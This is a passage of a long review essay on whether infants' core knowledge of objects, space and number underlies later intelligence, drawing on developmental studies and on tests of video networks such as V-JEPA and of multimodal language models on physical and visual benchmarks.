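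Processing speed and memory most likely explain the link. To get bored with a picture, a baby has to take it in, store it and recognise it the next time. A baby who does this quickly will look away sooner, and the same speed will later help with almost any item on an IQ test. The pictures don't have to show anything hidden, solid or falling, so a baby could do very well on this task without knowing that objects persist.

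Most violation-of-expectation experiments begin by showing infants an event repeatedly, so a fast learner might look longer at the impossible outcome just because it learned the set-up better. The meta-analysis by Kunin and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because infants who got bored faster did not react more strongly to unexpected events. If so, habituation speed, the infant measure with the best record of predicting IQ, varies separately from the reaction to unexpected events that is supposed to reveal physical knowledge. Correlations between habituation and IQ are therefore not evidence that physical knowledge builds intelligence.

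*Individual Differences in Infants' Curiosity Are Linked to Cognitive Capacity* (de Boer, Poli and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence on statistical intuition. Eight-month-old infants watched a shape that kept reappearing in one of four places, usually the same one. Some infants adjusted their looking more than others according to how much each appearance could teach them about where the shape would go next. Among 60 children, differences in this tendency accounted for 22% of the variation in IQ at three and a half.

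The 22% comes from a flexible model that can fit almost any smooth curve. The straight-line model that the researchers had registered in advance showed no relation (p = 0.27). When they split the children into thirds, only the most curious third, 20 children, showed a link. The measure also concerns where infants direct their attention, not whether they can judge if a handful of balls is a likely sample.

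Even much larger studies of this kind could not show that an ability is a prerequisite. Every pupil needs oxygen to think, but differences in blood oxygen do not explain who gets the best marks, because nearly everyone has enough. Similarly, if all babies know enough about objects for later learning, that knowledge could be necessary without predicting differences in later intelligence. A strong correlation could also come from mental speed, parents or genes. An experiment that changed the early ability would tell us more. Starr and colleagues cite two in which practice at estimating quantities without symbols improved people's symbolic arithmetic. For knowledge of objects, the nearest equivalent is an experiment that changes what infants have just seen.

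### Learning from surprise

In *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration*, Stahl and Feigenson (2015) showed 11-month-olds either an ordinary event, such as a ball stopping at a wall, or an impossible one, such as the ball passing through it. They then gave a short lesson in which the ball made a sound. Infants who had seen the impossible event learned to connect the ball with the sound, while those who had seen the ordinary event showed no sign of learning this. The surprise did not help infants learn about a different toy, so it had not simply made them more alert.

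Infants also investigated the toys in ways that suited the violation. They tended to bang a ball that had gone through a wall and to drop a toy that had floated. Perez and Feigenson (2022), in *Violations of expectation trigger infants to search for explanations*, asked whether this was just general excitement and found that infants lost their extra interest in the object once they had seen an explanation for what it did.

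This is the best evidence for how early physical knowledge could lead to later knowledge. A baby cannot study everything, and an expectation that turns out wrong is a good guide to what to study. The evidence also fits Baillargeon's idea that infants add a variable to their rule when it fails to explain what happened.

This mechanism still does not make early physical reasoning a prerequisite for later intelligence. The experiments measured learning a few minutes after the surprise, not years later. Infants also learn many things without seeing anything impossible, including the words "milk" and "dog". The mechanism requires only an expectation that can fail, and that expectation need not be about solid objects. For example, a child who expects to hear "goed" can also learn from the surprise of hearing "went".

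### Children who cannot see or move freely

Children who grew up without a particular ability offer more direct evidence of what later intelligence depends on. But most of the well-known cases involve children who lacked a sense or the free use of their limbs, not knowledge of the physical world.

In *Spatial knowledge and geometric representation in a child blind from birth*, Landau, Gleitman and Spelke (1981) tested a two-and-a-half-year-old girl who had been blind from birth. They had her walk from one object to each of two others, then asked her to go directly between those two, a route she had never taken. She could find the way, which required combining the lengths of the two walks with the angle between them. Blindfolded sighted children and adults could do it too.

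We can't tell from one child how typical this is, but her case is enough to refute the claim that nobody can learn the geometry of a room without sight. She learned it through some combination of touch, hearing, walking and whatever she was born with, so her case is not evidence about people who lack that knowledge. Helen Keller's case is even less of a test, since she lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, after most of the infant abilities appear.

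Blind babies fall behind on some tests. In the 1970s, the psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg reported that they did not reach for a toy they could only hear until late in their first year. Most blind children without other disabilities still learn to talk at close to the usual age, so if the late reaching means these babies were late to understand that the toy was there, that would be evidence against the causal claim. But they may have known the toy was there without reaching for it. Piaget made the mistake of assuming that babies who didn't search for an object didn't know it was there.

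Piaget thought that infants build their idea of a lasting object by acting on things, so a child who could barely handle anything should have trouble forming it. In the 1960s, the Canadian psychologist Thérèse Gouin Décarie tested young children whose limbs had not developed normally because their mothers had taken the drug thalidomide during pregnancy. Most of them understood that hidden objects continue to exist. However, many could still pick things up with short arms, feet or mouth, so the study shows that children can develop this understanding without normal hands, but not whether they can develop it without acting on objects.

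Children with spinal muscular atrophy provide a stronger test. This genetic disease weakens the muscles but leaves thinking intact, and many children with it never crawl or walk. Rivière and Lécuyer (2003), in *The C-not-B error*, gave such children a hiding game at about two and a half. An adult's hand carried a toy past several hiding places and left it at the second to last. The children with the disease found the toy more often than healthy children of the same age, who often searched at the last place the hand had been.

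Rivière and Lécuyer suspected that the healthy children reached before thinking. In a later experiment, they put small weights on healthy toddlers' arms, and the toddlers made fewer mistakes. The two-year-olds who looked for Hood's ball in the wrong cup may also have reached too soon, in which case they knew more about solid shelves than their choices showed. Children with spinal muscular atrophy can still see, though, and other people carry them and move things in front of them. Their results show that a child can learn about hidden objects with very little movement, but they don't show that a child can do without that knowledge.

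### Williams syndrome

Williams syndrome is closer to a case where one of the infant abilities is itself missing. People with it lack about two dozen genes on one copy of chromosome 7. They typically find it very hard to copy a drawing or a pattern of blocks, yet they speak fluently and have good vocabularies for their overall level of ability. This contrast between a strong and a weak ability in the same person is called a dissociation.

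Copying a block pattern is more complicated than anything infants do, but *Impaired geometric reorientation caused by genetic defect* (Lakusta, Dessalegn and Landau, 2010) tested a simpler skill by repeating the experiment with a toy hidden in the corner of a rectangular room. Toddlers of 18 months can use the shape of the room to find the toy after being disoriented, but people with Williams syndrome did not. They did better when one wall was blue. When they had not been disoriented, they found the toy almost every time, so they knew it was still where they had last seen it.

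People with Williams syndrome talk well, but their ability to use room geometry, which Spelke considers a foundation of human thought, seems to be weak or unreliable rather than absent. *Geometric and featural systems, separable and combined* (Ferrara and Landau, 2015) found that many of them could use a room's geometry when its layout was changed slightly. If they lacked the ability entirely, their speech would show that room geometry is not a causal prerequisite for language.

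We also can't use the syndrome to learn whether high general intelligence requires geometry, because most people with the syndrome have an intellectual disability. The missing genes affect the brain in many ways, so they could cause both the disability and the poor geometry, without the poor geometry holding back other kinds of thinking. People with the syndrome do still understand that hidden objects persist.

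Few human cases therefore test necessity directly, because all of these children and adults expect objects to persist and block one another. A proper test would need an otherwise bright person who had never had that expectation, and such a person may not exist.

### What carries over to machines

Human evidence is more useful for ruling out requirements than for establishing them. The blind girl's case refutes the claim that every learner, human or machine, needs vision to understand the layout of a room. Evidence from children with spinal muscular atrophy counts against the idea that a system must have handled objects extensively to know that they persist.

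The girl managed without one of the usual sources of spatial knowledge, but this doesn't show that a machine could learn about space from text alone. She could still walk, touch the furniture and hear her own footsteps, and she had a brain that evolved in animals that needed to find their way around. A language model has none of these advantages.

Evidence that one ability supports another in children is harder to apply to AI. Even if a better sense of shape in infancy leads to better mathematics at four, the reason might be that children learn to count with blocks and fingers, or that the human brain reuses its spatial processing for numbers. These explanations might not apply to an AI system that first learns about numbers from written proofs.

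Researchers can't raise a child in a world without solid objects to see what else the child learns, but they can train two otherwise similar AI systems, one with experience of solid objects and one without.

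## Whether machines can learn these abilities from video or text

Engineers could build some of an infant's knowledge into a machine, for example by giving it a scene already divided into objects. Or they could train a general-purpose network on large amounts of video or text and hope it learns the same things. If general training produces the infant abilities, a highly intelligent system without them may never exist, and we may never be able to test directly whether general intelligence requires them. If general training doesn't produce them, AI systems can keep improving at other things, and we will learn how capable a system can become without these abilities.

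The results so far are mixed. Networks trained only to predict hidden parts of ordinary videos can detect when an object vanishes in a simple animation. In realistic scenes they do little better than guessing, and a moving ball usually disappears from the predictions of one of the best-known networks within half a second of going out of sight. Almost all of this research concerns objects. None of the video studies below tests whether a model can judge quantities, and geometry appears mainly in questions such as whether a ball fits through a gap.

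### Starting with objects

Weihs and colleagues published InfLevel, a test of continuity, solidity and gravity, in 2022. In their 60 experiments, ten kinds of video network scored at or near chance. *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025) reports that these networks had learned to recognise actions, and that the experiments measured how unusual the impossible videos were to the networks. A network can learn to label videos "throwing" or "pouring" without predicting what comes next, so these failures are weak evidence about networks that do predict.

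*Intuitive physics learning in a deep-learning model inspired by developmental psychology* (Piloto, Weinstein and colleagues, 2022) reported success with a network called PLATO, which watched short animations and predicted how the objects in them would move. In tests with matched sets of possible and impossible 15-frame videos, its predictions were less accurate for the impossible ones. But PLATO did not have to find the objects, because its input marked which parts of the image belonged to which object. Versions without separate representations of objects did much worse.

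PLATO's success supports one part of the core knowledge hypothesis, that dividing the world into objects makes its behaviour easier to learn. It gives less support to the rest, because PLATO learned from the animations that objects persist and block one another, rather than having this built in. The comparison also shows only that a built-in division into objects helped a small network trained on little data. A larger network might learn to find the objects too.

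### How V-JEPA learns from video

V-JEPA, a network from Meta that LeCun helped to develop, starts with no built-in concept of objects. During training, it receives a video with large blocks missing. An encoder turns the remaining video into a long list of numbers, called a representation, and a predictor uses it to estimate the representation of the missing blocks. Training adjusts the encoder and predictor to reduce the sum of the absolute differences between this estimate and the representation of the actual missing blocks.

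V-JEPA predicts representations of the missing parts of a video rather than their pixels. Quanta Magazine (2025) explains the advantage with a street scene in which leaves flutter unpredictably. A network that predicts pixels must predict the details of every leaf, while V-JEPA can omit the leaves from its representation and keep the cars. But V-JEPA could also omit everything, since its predictions would be perfect if every video had the same representation. To make this less likely, a second encoder produces the target representations, and its parameters are a slow-moving average of the first encoder's.

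Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, ran violation-of-expectation tests on a trained network and computed its "surprise".

1. The encoder represents a few frames of the test video.
2. The predictor estimates the representation of the frames that come next.
3. The encoder represents the frames that actually came next. The distance between the two representations is the surprise at that moment.
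4. The researchers repeat this along the whole video and average the results. Of two matched videos, the one with the higher average counts as the network's choice for the impossible one.

V-JEPA chose correctly 98% of the time on IntPhys, a set of simple computer animations in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. Untrained networks with the same design scored close to 50%, the score expected from guessing. On InfLevel, V-JEPA averaged 62%. It did fairly well when objects vanished (72%), but no better than an untrained network on gravity and solidity.

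Spelke's group found a different order in infants, who reacted to a ball passing through a shelf before they reacted to one hanging in the air. On a third test, V-JEPA scored 98% on whether objects need support, but training did not clearly improve its score on solidity. Garrido and colleagues suggest several reasons for the weak results. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds of video at a time, but InfLevel's gravity and solidity videos depend on something shown earlier. Contact between objects may also be too rare in the training videos, or a learner may have to handle objects itself.

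The network needed surprisingly little video. A version trained on 128 hours of tutorial videos, such as cooking lessons, still scored above 70% on every property tested in this comparison. A three-month-old has been awake for longer than that. But the network went through those 128 hours about 2,000 times, the equivalent of 30 years of viewing.

Garrido and colleagues conclude from tests of V-JEPA that core knowledge does not have to be built in. A single network that learned it from scratch would be enough to show this, provided it learned the ability and not just how to pass the test. But Hu, Kanwisher and Pramod, in *Critically Evaluating Physical Reasoning in Computational Models*, point out that a ball that jumps across the screen violates the low-level patterns of natural video as well as physics, so V-JEPA might detect the sudden change without representing a ball.

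Also, V-JEPA's method may not explain its score. *Back to the Features* (2025) reports that Cosmos, an Nvidia network that predicts the next piece of a compressed video, scored between 98% and 100% on all three parts of IntPhys. Bordes and colleagues got only 85% from a version of Cosmos, which shows how much these scores depend on how researchers compute surprise.

### Harder videos

IntPhys 2 makes it harder for a model to pass by detecting something odd on the screen. In one scene, a silver ball rolls down a path and either swerves or goes straight on. It has to swerve if a brick is in the way, and should go straight on otherwise. Each movement is therefore possible in one video and impossible in another, so the movement alone doesn't show whether a video is possible. The scenes are also more realistic and hide things for longer, and in some of them the camera turns away and back.

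Most of the scores collapsed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers that Bordes and colleagues report.

| Tested on the videos | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 |
| V-JEPA 2, its successor | 87.2 | 57.5 |
| Cosmos | 85.4 | 49.4 |
| VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels | 59.4 | 53.8 |
| Human adults | – | 96.4 |

The figures make the models look slightly better than they are, because Bordes and colleagues ran most models about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best run.

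V-JEPA's score near 50% has at least two possible explanations. The model may have nothing like object permanence, or it may have something like it that fails when an object stays hidden for longer than the model's few seconds of memory. Baillargeon explains infants' failures in the second way, arguing that they apply the right principle to too little information. Giving V-JEPA a longer memory would be a fairly ordinary engineering problem.

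Later models have done a little better on tests like this. In *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics*, Villar-Corrales, Rust and colleagues (2026) trained a model related to V-JEPA on video with its soundtrack and built a test that requires both. The model averaged 65.5% on the part where it had to match a sound to the right event. People scored between 84% and 99% across the scenarios, so training with sound has not brought the model to human level.

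### An infant's view

If the kind of video matters more than the amount, a network might learn better from what a child sees than from cooking lessons. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras that three children wore for about two hours a week. The model scored 50% on IntPhys 2, the score expected from guessing.

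Every other model in the comparison also did badly, so this result is not the clear failure it appears to be. V-JEPA 2, with well over 3,000 times as much video, scored 52%. A V-JEPA model trained on 128 hours of tutorials scored 54%, although Garrido and colleagues had found that this much tutorial video was enough to do well on the original IntPhys. A test this hard for all the models can't show which training videos are better, so the original IntPhys, which is easier, would have been more informative.

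The recordings also leave out parts of an infant's experience. The children were between 6 and 32 months old, so the cameras missed the months in which babies first react to hidden objects. Video also doesn't record the child's decision to turn its head or push a cup. Su and colleagues suspect that the network lacks this link between action and sight. They may be right, but the children with spinal muscular atrophy learned to find hidden toys while moving very little on their own.

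### What a model holds and what it uses

Researchers often test what a network has learned by training a probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal numbers as input. If the probe can be used to determine whether there is a ball in a box, that information is decodable from the numbers, but the network may not use it.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, found such a gap inside V-JEPA 2. They showed the network animations of a ball moving across the screen, then withheld the strip of the picture it was moving through. They checked whether the network's prediction for that strip was closer to a video where the ball carries on or to one where it vanishes. In the first moment, the prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 92% of 60 scenes, but about a quarter of a second later this was true in none. When the ball had stopped before it was hidden,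 the prediction was closer to the video with the ball in 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last visible frame would have given about 97%.

The result depends somewhat on the conditions. When the researchers also hid most of the surrounding picture, as happens in training, one of three sizes of the network kept predicting the ball for 1.1 seconds. A faint trace of the ball also remained in the predictions after they began to favour its absence.

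Xie and Alanwar then had a box close over the ball. A probe of the encoder's output could tell whether the ball was inside the closed box with at least 91% accuracy for the next three and a half seconds. The same probe, applied to the predictor's output, found the ball in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. The encoder has access to the earlier frames where the ball was visible, so this is not quite memory. But the information was available to the predictor, which made almost no use of it. Since surprise depends on the predictor, a system can encode information about a hidden object and still not react when the object vanishes.

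Researchers have tried to show that a network uses the information it contains, by changing that information and observing the effect. In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) trained a probe to separate possible from impossible IntPhys videos using the internal activations of VideoMAE, a network that predicts pixels. Adding the pattern the probe detects made every video count as impossible, and subtracting it made every video count as possible.

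Alam takes this as evidence that one can steer the network's physical reasoning. However, the experiment measured the effect with the probe itself, and adding enough of the pattern a probe responds to will trigger it whether or not the network uses that pattern. Changes after the network's fifth layer would also be expected to have no effect, since the probe takes its reading at that layer. A better experiment would measure the network's output, such as the video it goes on to predict.

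### Video generators

Programs that make videos from a picture or a description have to produce moving objects, so they may learn how objects behave. A common type starts from random noise and removes it step by step until a video remains. In *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026) ran this process backwards, from an existing test video towards noise, and trained probes on the generator's internal numbers along the way.

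The probes could often distinguish possible videos from impossible ones. Their accuracy, averaged over IntPhys and InfLevel, was 81% for WAN, the best of three generators, and 71% for a version of V-JEPA 2. A generator receives its videos in compressed form, and probes on the compressed videos scored 50%, so the difference between possible and impossible must become readable inside the generator. In another set of videos, probes could also recover a ball's launch position and speed.

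These figures are not comparable with the surprise scores, because the probes learned from 60% of the test videos, each labelled as possible or impossible. Infants receive no such labels. A probe trained this way might pick up a visual oddity that the impossible videos share, as Hu and colleagues worried. On IntPhys 2, where such oddities are harder to find, the probes scored between about 55% and 68% for all the generators and all the other networks.

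Esmati and colleagues also disrupted one layer of a generator at a time while it made a video. Disrupting early layers generally made the video least plausible, although the probes had worked best on middle layers. The layers where information is easiest to read are therefore not necessarily the ones where it has the most influence. This is only partial evidence of what the generator uses, because they judged plausibility with the same kind of probe.

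They claim in their subtitle that these models "know more than they show". *The Flip Test* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports less favourable results for the videos that models generate. It gave 11 video models pairs of nearly identical pictures with opposite outcomes. In one pair, a box on a table is a few millimetres short of the point where it would tip off in one picture, and a few millimetres past it in the other. A model passes a pair if it generates a correct video for both pictures. The best model passed 18.3% of the pairs, below the 25% expected from flipping a coin for each picture.

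A model can do worse than a coin flip because the models mostly showed the same outcome for both pictures (in 89% of the simulated pairs that the judges could read clearly), and a model that always does this passes none of the pairs. A model was about as likely to change its outcome for a small shift that didn't affect the correct outcome as for one that did.

The video models had much more trouble choosing the right outcome than drawing it. When the researchers told the best model what would happen, its score rose to 73.7%. The pictures also contained enough information, since a program that wrote code to measure them solved 93% of the real-world pairs. Adding a physics simulator hardly changed that program's answers. The video models failed to work out from the picture exactly where the box stood.

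*The Flip Test* is therefore poor evidence about the infant abilities in particular. Infants of six and a half months consider how much of a box is supported, but they are not expected to judge this to the millimetre. Many of the test's other tasks involve friction, levers or fluids, which are well beyond what infants know. A model could fail nearly all of these tasks and still treat objects as solid and lasting.

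Esmati and colleagues tested whether a video generator's internal numbers distinguish a good outcome from a bad one once the whole video is available, while Luo, Yu and colleagues asked for a prediction of the outcome. Studies of children differ in the same way. Infants' looking times measure whether they recognise a violation, while two-year-olds searching for Hood's ball have to predict where it ends up. For networks too, recognising a violation seems to be easier than predicting an outcome.

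### Teaching object permanence

If ordinary video does not teach models enough about hidden objects, animations designed for that purpose might. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Object Permanence in World Models*, wrote 150 small programs that produce animations based on infant experiments. For example, a ball rolls into a tunnel and comes out, or someone hides a ball under one of three cups and turns the table. They generated 10,000 examples from each program, with varied colours, lighting and layouts, and trained a video model to continue each animation from its midpoint.

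Twenty people compared the trained model's videos with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model had made each video. The trained model came third overall. It ranked first when a screen passed in front of still objects, but eighth when objects collided. Each model took part in about 50 comparisons, so the difference between neighbouring ranks means little.

The test does not show whether the training transfers to new kinds of events. Its 300 questions came from the same 150 programs as the training examples, two from each. The model had never seen those exact animations, but it had seen thousands with the same plot. The two models that tied for the highest score had not trained on these animations. Zhang and colleagues also did not include the original model without this training, so we can't tell how much the training improved it. To test transfer, they could leave one kind of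 event out of training, such as everything with cups and boxes, and then test the model on it.

Xie and Alanwar's training experiments come closer to a test of transfer. They gave V-JEPA 2's predictor 3,000 short rounds of training on animations where a ball goes into a box that later opens. Before the training, it almost never predicted that the ball would still be in a moving box. Afterwards, it always did. It still did so in 85% to 97% of cases when the background was natural video, which it had not seen in this training. So the ability, at least in this narrow form, could be added with little training and without redesigning the network.

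But the network learned something closer to a habit than to an understanding of hidden objects. In a related test without a box, it kept predicting a hidden ball for over a second even when the last frames showed that the ball had gone. When the researchers used real hands closing over a coin, the encoder lost track of the coin, so they had to retrain it too. In a small number of new clips, the retrained networks could mostly tell a hand that held a coin from one that did not, but their IntPhys scores fell to 27% and 31%, well below chance.

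A better score on IntPhys, a test of object permanence, may not mean that a network has learned object permanence. After the lessons with boxes, the network's score rose from 84% to 93%. It rose just as much after lessons with no hidden contents, and it reached 89% after lessons in which every object jumped to a random place in every frame. Xie and Alanwar conclude that, for these networks, the score does not show whether the predictor retains hidden objects.

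None of these experiments suggests that a network needs an infant's knowledge built in from the start. V-JEPA 2 had most of the necessary information about the ball in the box, and a little extra training changed how its predictor used that information. More of the ordinary training, on natural video with blocks missing, was enough for another version to keep track of a moving ball for more than a second. What a network keeps track of seems to depend on its training videos and on which parts of them it has to predict. This supports the view that a system could acquire the infant abilities late, though no network here has yet acquired them in the general form that adults have.

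### Learning from text

Text can only describe moving objects. Research on what a model can learn about the physical world from descriptions began with space and colour, where the right structure is easy to specify. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, Patel and Pavlick (2022) typed out small grids with a mark in one position and told GPT-3, a model trained only on text, which ones to call "left". They then tested it on "right". They did the same with colours, written as numerical codes.

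The largest version of GPT-3 could apply several words that the examples had not covered, while smaller models did poorly. Its training data presumably included many colour codes from the web, so Patel and Pavlick also rotated the whole set of colours, which kept the relations between them but made the familiar codes wrong. The model did better with the rotated colours than with random ones. It seems to have learned how colours relate to one another and needed only a few examples to connect those relations to something outside language.

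In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama 2 models the names of places and trained probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the models' internal activations. The probes worked well on places left out of their training, so the models had something like a rough map of the world.

Knowing where cities are is very different from having an infant's sense of space. For example, knowing that Lisbon is west of Madrid does not help anyone find a toy in the corner of a room. The probes show that the model contains geographic information, but to know that the model relies on it, researchers would have to change that information and see the model's answers change.

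Li and colleagues did that kind of experiment with a much simpler world in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). They trained a small language model on lists of moves in the board game Othello. It never saw a board, but probes could read from its internal numbers which player's disc lay on each square. When the researchers altered the numbers for one square, the model's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so the model was using the board it had worked out from the moves.

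Othello requires a kind of permanence, because a disc stays on the board long after the last move that involved it. A network can evidently learn from a sequence of symbols to keep track of things that no longer appear in the sequence. But Othello has only 64 squares and exact rules, and the list of moves always determines the position. Ordinary text leaves out most of what happens to an everyday object such as a cup, because readers already know it.

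Learning from text alone may limit how well models understand words tied to the senses and movement. Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's ratings. The models agreed well with people on qualities such as how emotional a word is, less on how much it involves the senses, and least on how much it involves moving parts of the body. Models that had also trained on images were closer to people on visual qualities.

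A rating of the word "cup" is only indirect evidence about whether a model would expect a cup to stay behind a box. Studying what text alone can teach has also become harder, because most leading models now train on images too.

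## Whether highly capable AI models lack the infant abilities

The video networks that lose track of a hidden ball have few other abilities, so their failures don't show whether general intelligence requires the infant abilities. A counterexample would be a system that has high general intelligence but lacks those abilities. The best candidates are the large multimodal models behind products like ChatGPT and Claude. Their mathematical ability is easy to document, but it is much harder to show that they lack something babies have.

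### Mathematics and other abstract tasks

On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space linearly. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every bounded operator on a standard kind of infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller closed subspace into itself, other than the one containing only zero. An internal Claude model found an operator that does not. Antipov's *5 страниц против столетия исследований* (2026) reports that the proof takes five pages. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal version, which passed three proof checkers.

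None of the tests of everyday ability discussed below includes that internal model, so Anthropic's released model, Claude Fable 5, allows a cleaner comparison. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used it to refute the Jacobian conjecture of 1939. The conjecture held that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant is a non-zero constant, another polynomial map can undo it. According to The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Alpöge and the model found a map of three-dimensional space that meets this condition but cannot be undone. The same model scored 34.5% on Humanity's Sixth Sense, the test with the library-shelf question.

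Other released models have a similar profile. The table gives their scores on that test and on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports them.

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (%) | Humanity's Sixth Sense (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 53.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8 | 40.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8 | 34.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0 | 30.0 |
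| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2 | 30.5 |

The gap between the two columns means little by itself, because each score depends on how hard the questions are. Comparing the scores with human performance is more informative. Very few people could solve a Tier 4 problem, but ordinary adults get 93.1% on the visual test. In that sense, the models' mathematical ability and everyday visual judgement are clearly dissociated.

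The models that do better at mathematics also tend to do better on the visual test. This is weak evidence that one ability helps the other, because the comparison covers only five models from two companies, and newer models are usually better at most things.

Mathematics is only one part of general intelligence. LeCun's preferred measure is how quickly a system learns new tasks, and ARC-AGI-3 tests something close to that by putting a model in unfamiliar interactive environments. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, says the model used its actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The ARC tests are meant to require no prior knowledge beyond core knowledge, such as the idea of an object. The result counts against the view that the model has no such knowledge, although solving a puzzle on a grid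 is very different from reasoning about a cup behind a box.

AI models still have limits in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five models 68 open problems from the collection named after the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved 3% of them, or about two. No human had solved any of these problems, so the model's failure on the rest does not put it below a well-educated adult.

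### Tests of children's and adults' abilities

Three of the best-known tests in this area measure what older children or adults can do, so a model could fail all of them and still have the abilities of a one-year-old.

Humanity's Sixth Sense is a test for adults. Its 522 questions include whether a car would fit between two parked ones and why someone in a video stops running after a bus. Models answer in their own words, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every requirement on a checklist. When Guo and colleagues removed the images and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6%, so the model was not simply guessing from the wording.

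No baby could answer any of these questions, and many of them have little to do with physics. The models did worst on the social questions, averaging 24.4%, compared with 34.1% on the rest. On the physical and spatial questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 53.6%, the same as its overall score, and people scored 94.9%. If the models lacked only an understanding of the physical world, we would expect them to do worst on the physical and spatial questions.

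*BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) has 388 questions that draw on textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development. The tasks include counting patterns and matching an object to its shadow. Despite the name, the youngest children it uses as a reference are three years old. Adults scored 94.1%. The best model in January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%, and in a pilot study it scored about 20 points lower than six-year-olds.

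One of its tasks, following a line through a tangle, somewhat resembles an infant ability. Four-month-olds seem to notice whether a moving object's path is connected, although a drawn line is different from a path of motion. People got 89.5% of the tangle questions right, GPT-5.2 got 31.6% and Gemini 3 Pro got 13.2%. These scores predate Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show whether the models with the best mathematical results still have this weakness.

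*LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) compared models with 1,547 children aged 5 to 12 in Colombia, Canada and Germany. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question in the analysis correctly. All the models scored close to chance on the mental rotation task, which requires telling a turned shape from its mirror image.

This dissociation is relevant because infants can also tell a shape from its mirror image. In Lauer and Lourenco's study, infants who were better at this tended to be better at mathematics at age four. The models get perfect marks in school mathematics but score close to chance on rotation, so whatever connects the two abilities in children does not seem to connect them in models.

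Tan and colleagues shrank every picture to 512 by 512 pixels and capped the length of the models' answers, which may have lowered the models' performance. They also point out that specialised vision networks can do mental rotation very well, so the weakness lies in these models and the way companies train them, not in neural networks in general.

*BabyVLM-V2* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a less well-known test, which comes closest to infancy in the ages it covers. It adapts ten tasks on spatial reasoning, memory and vocabulary from the NIH Baby Toolbox, a set of tests for children up to three and a half. A small model that the researchers trained from scratch beat GPT-4o on some of the tasks, so those tasks evidently don't require a large model.

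### Core knowledge in multimodal models

Li, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, tested some of the infant abilities more directly. They wrote 1,503 questions about 12 abilities and asked 230 models to answer them. In one test of object permanence, a video shows someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. The comparison group was again adults. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent, for GPT-4o and o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers.

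| Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden objects still exist | 88.1 | 52.9 | 57.0 |
| Objects persist as connected wholes | 78.9 | 63.4 | 64.0 |
| Basic properties of space | 75.6 | 68.0 | 61.2 |
| Intuitive physics | 91.5 | 58.8 | 75.5 |
| Mechanical reasoning | 87.7 | 77.5 | 85.1 |
| Understanding intentions | 82.0 | 85.2 | 87.5 |
| Using tools | 91.9 | 96.9 | 98.2 |

GPT-4o and o1 match or beat people at understanding intentions and using tools, which children master later, but do much worse on hidden objects. But InternVL3-78B, an open-weight model, scored 74% on hidden objects and only 35% on intentions. If a model can have either strength without the other, the scores may reflect differences in training more than a general rule that early abilities are hard for machines.

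Li and colleagues also tested whether larger models do better by fitting a straight line to score against model size for each ability. For seven of the nine abilities that children acquire earlier, the line was significantly less steep than for the abilities that children acquire last. Larger models did worse at perspective-taking, which means working out what someone else can see.

Li and colleagues' conclusion that scaling alone cannot give models core knowledge is too strong, because their results show slower improvement for most of these abilities, not none. The open models in the study also ranged from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters, and size is only one of the differences between generations of models. However, more deliberate reasoning did not clearly help, since they found no significant difference between models that reason at length and similar ones that do not for 10 of the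 12 abilities.

A model could also get the right answer for the wrong reason. To control for this, Li and colleagues altered the images for 45 of the questions so that each question had the opposite answer. One question, for instance, involves a bridge that seems to narrow with distance but whose real width does not change. A model that has only learned the usual answer will be right about the original image and wrong about the altered one.

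Some models did this, including GPT-4o, which was among the best performers overall. Others did badly on the originals and well on the altered images, which suggests that their errors were systematic. Most did better than chance on both but worse than people. Li and colleagues take the results to show that larger models rely more on shortcuts. However, they report that a model's size had no straightforward relation to how easily the altered images fooled it. The sample of 45 pairs is also small. The safest conclusion is that most models had a partial and unreliable version of the abilities.

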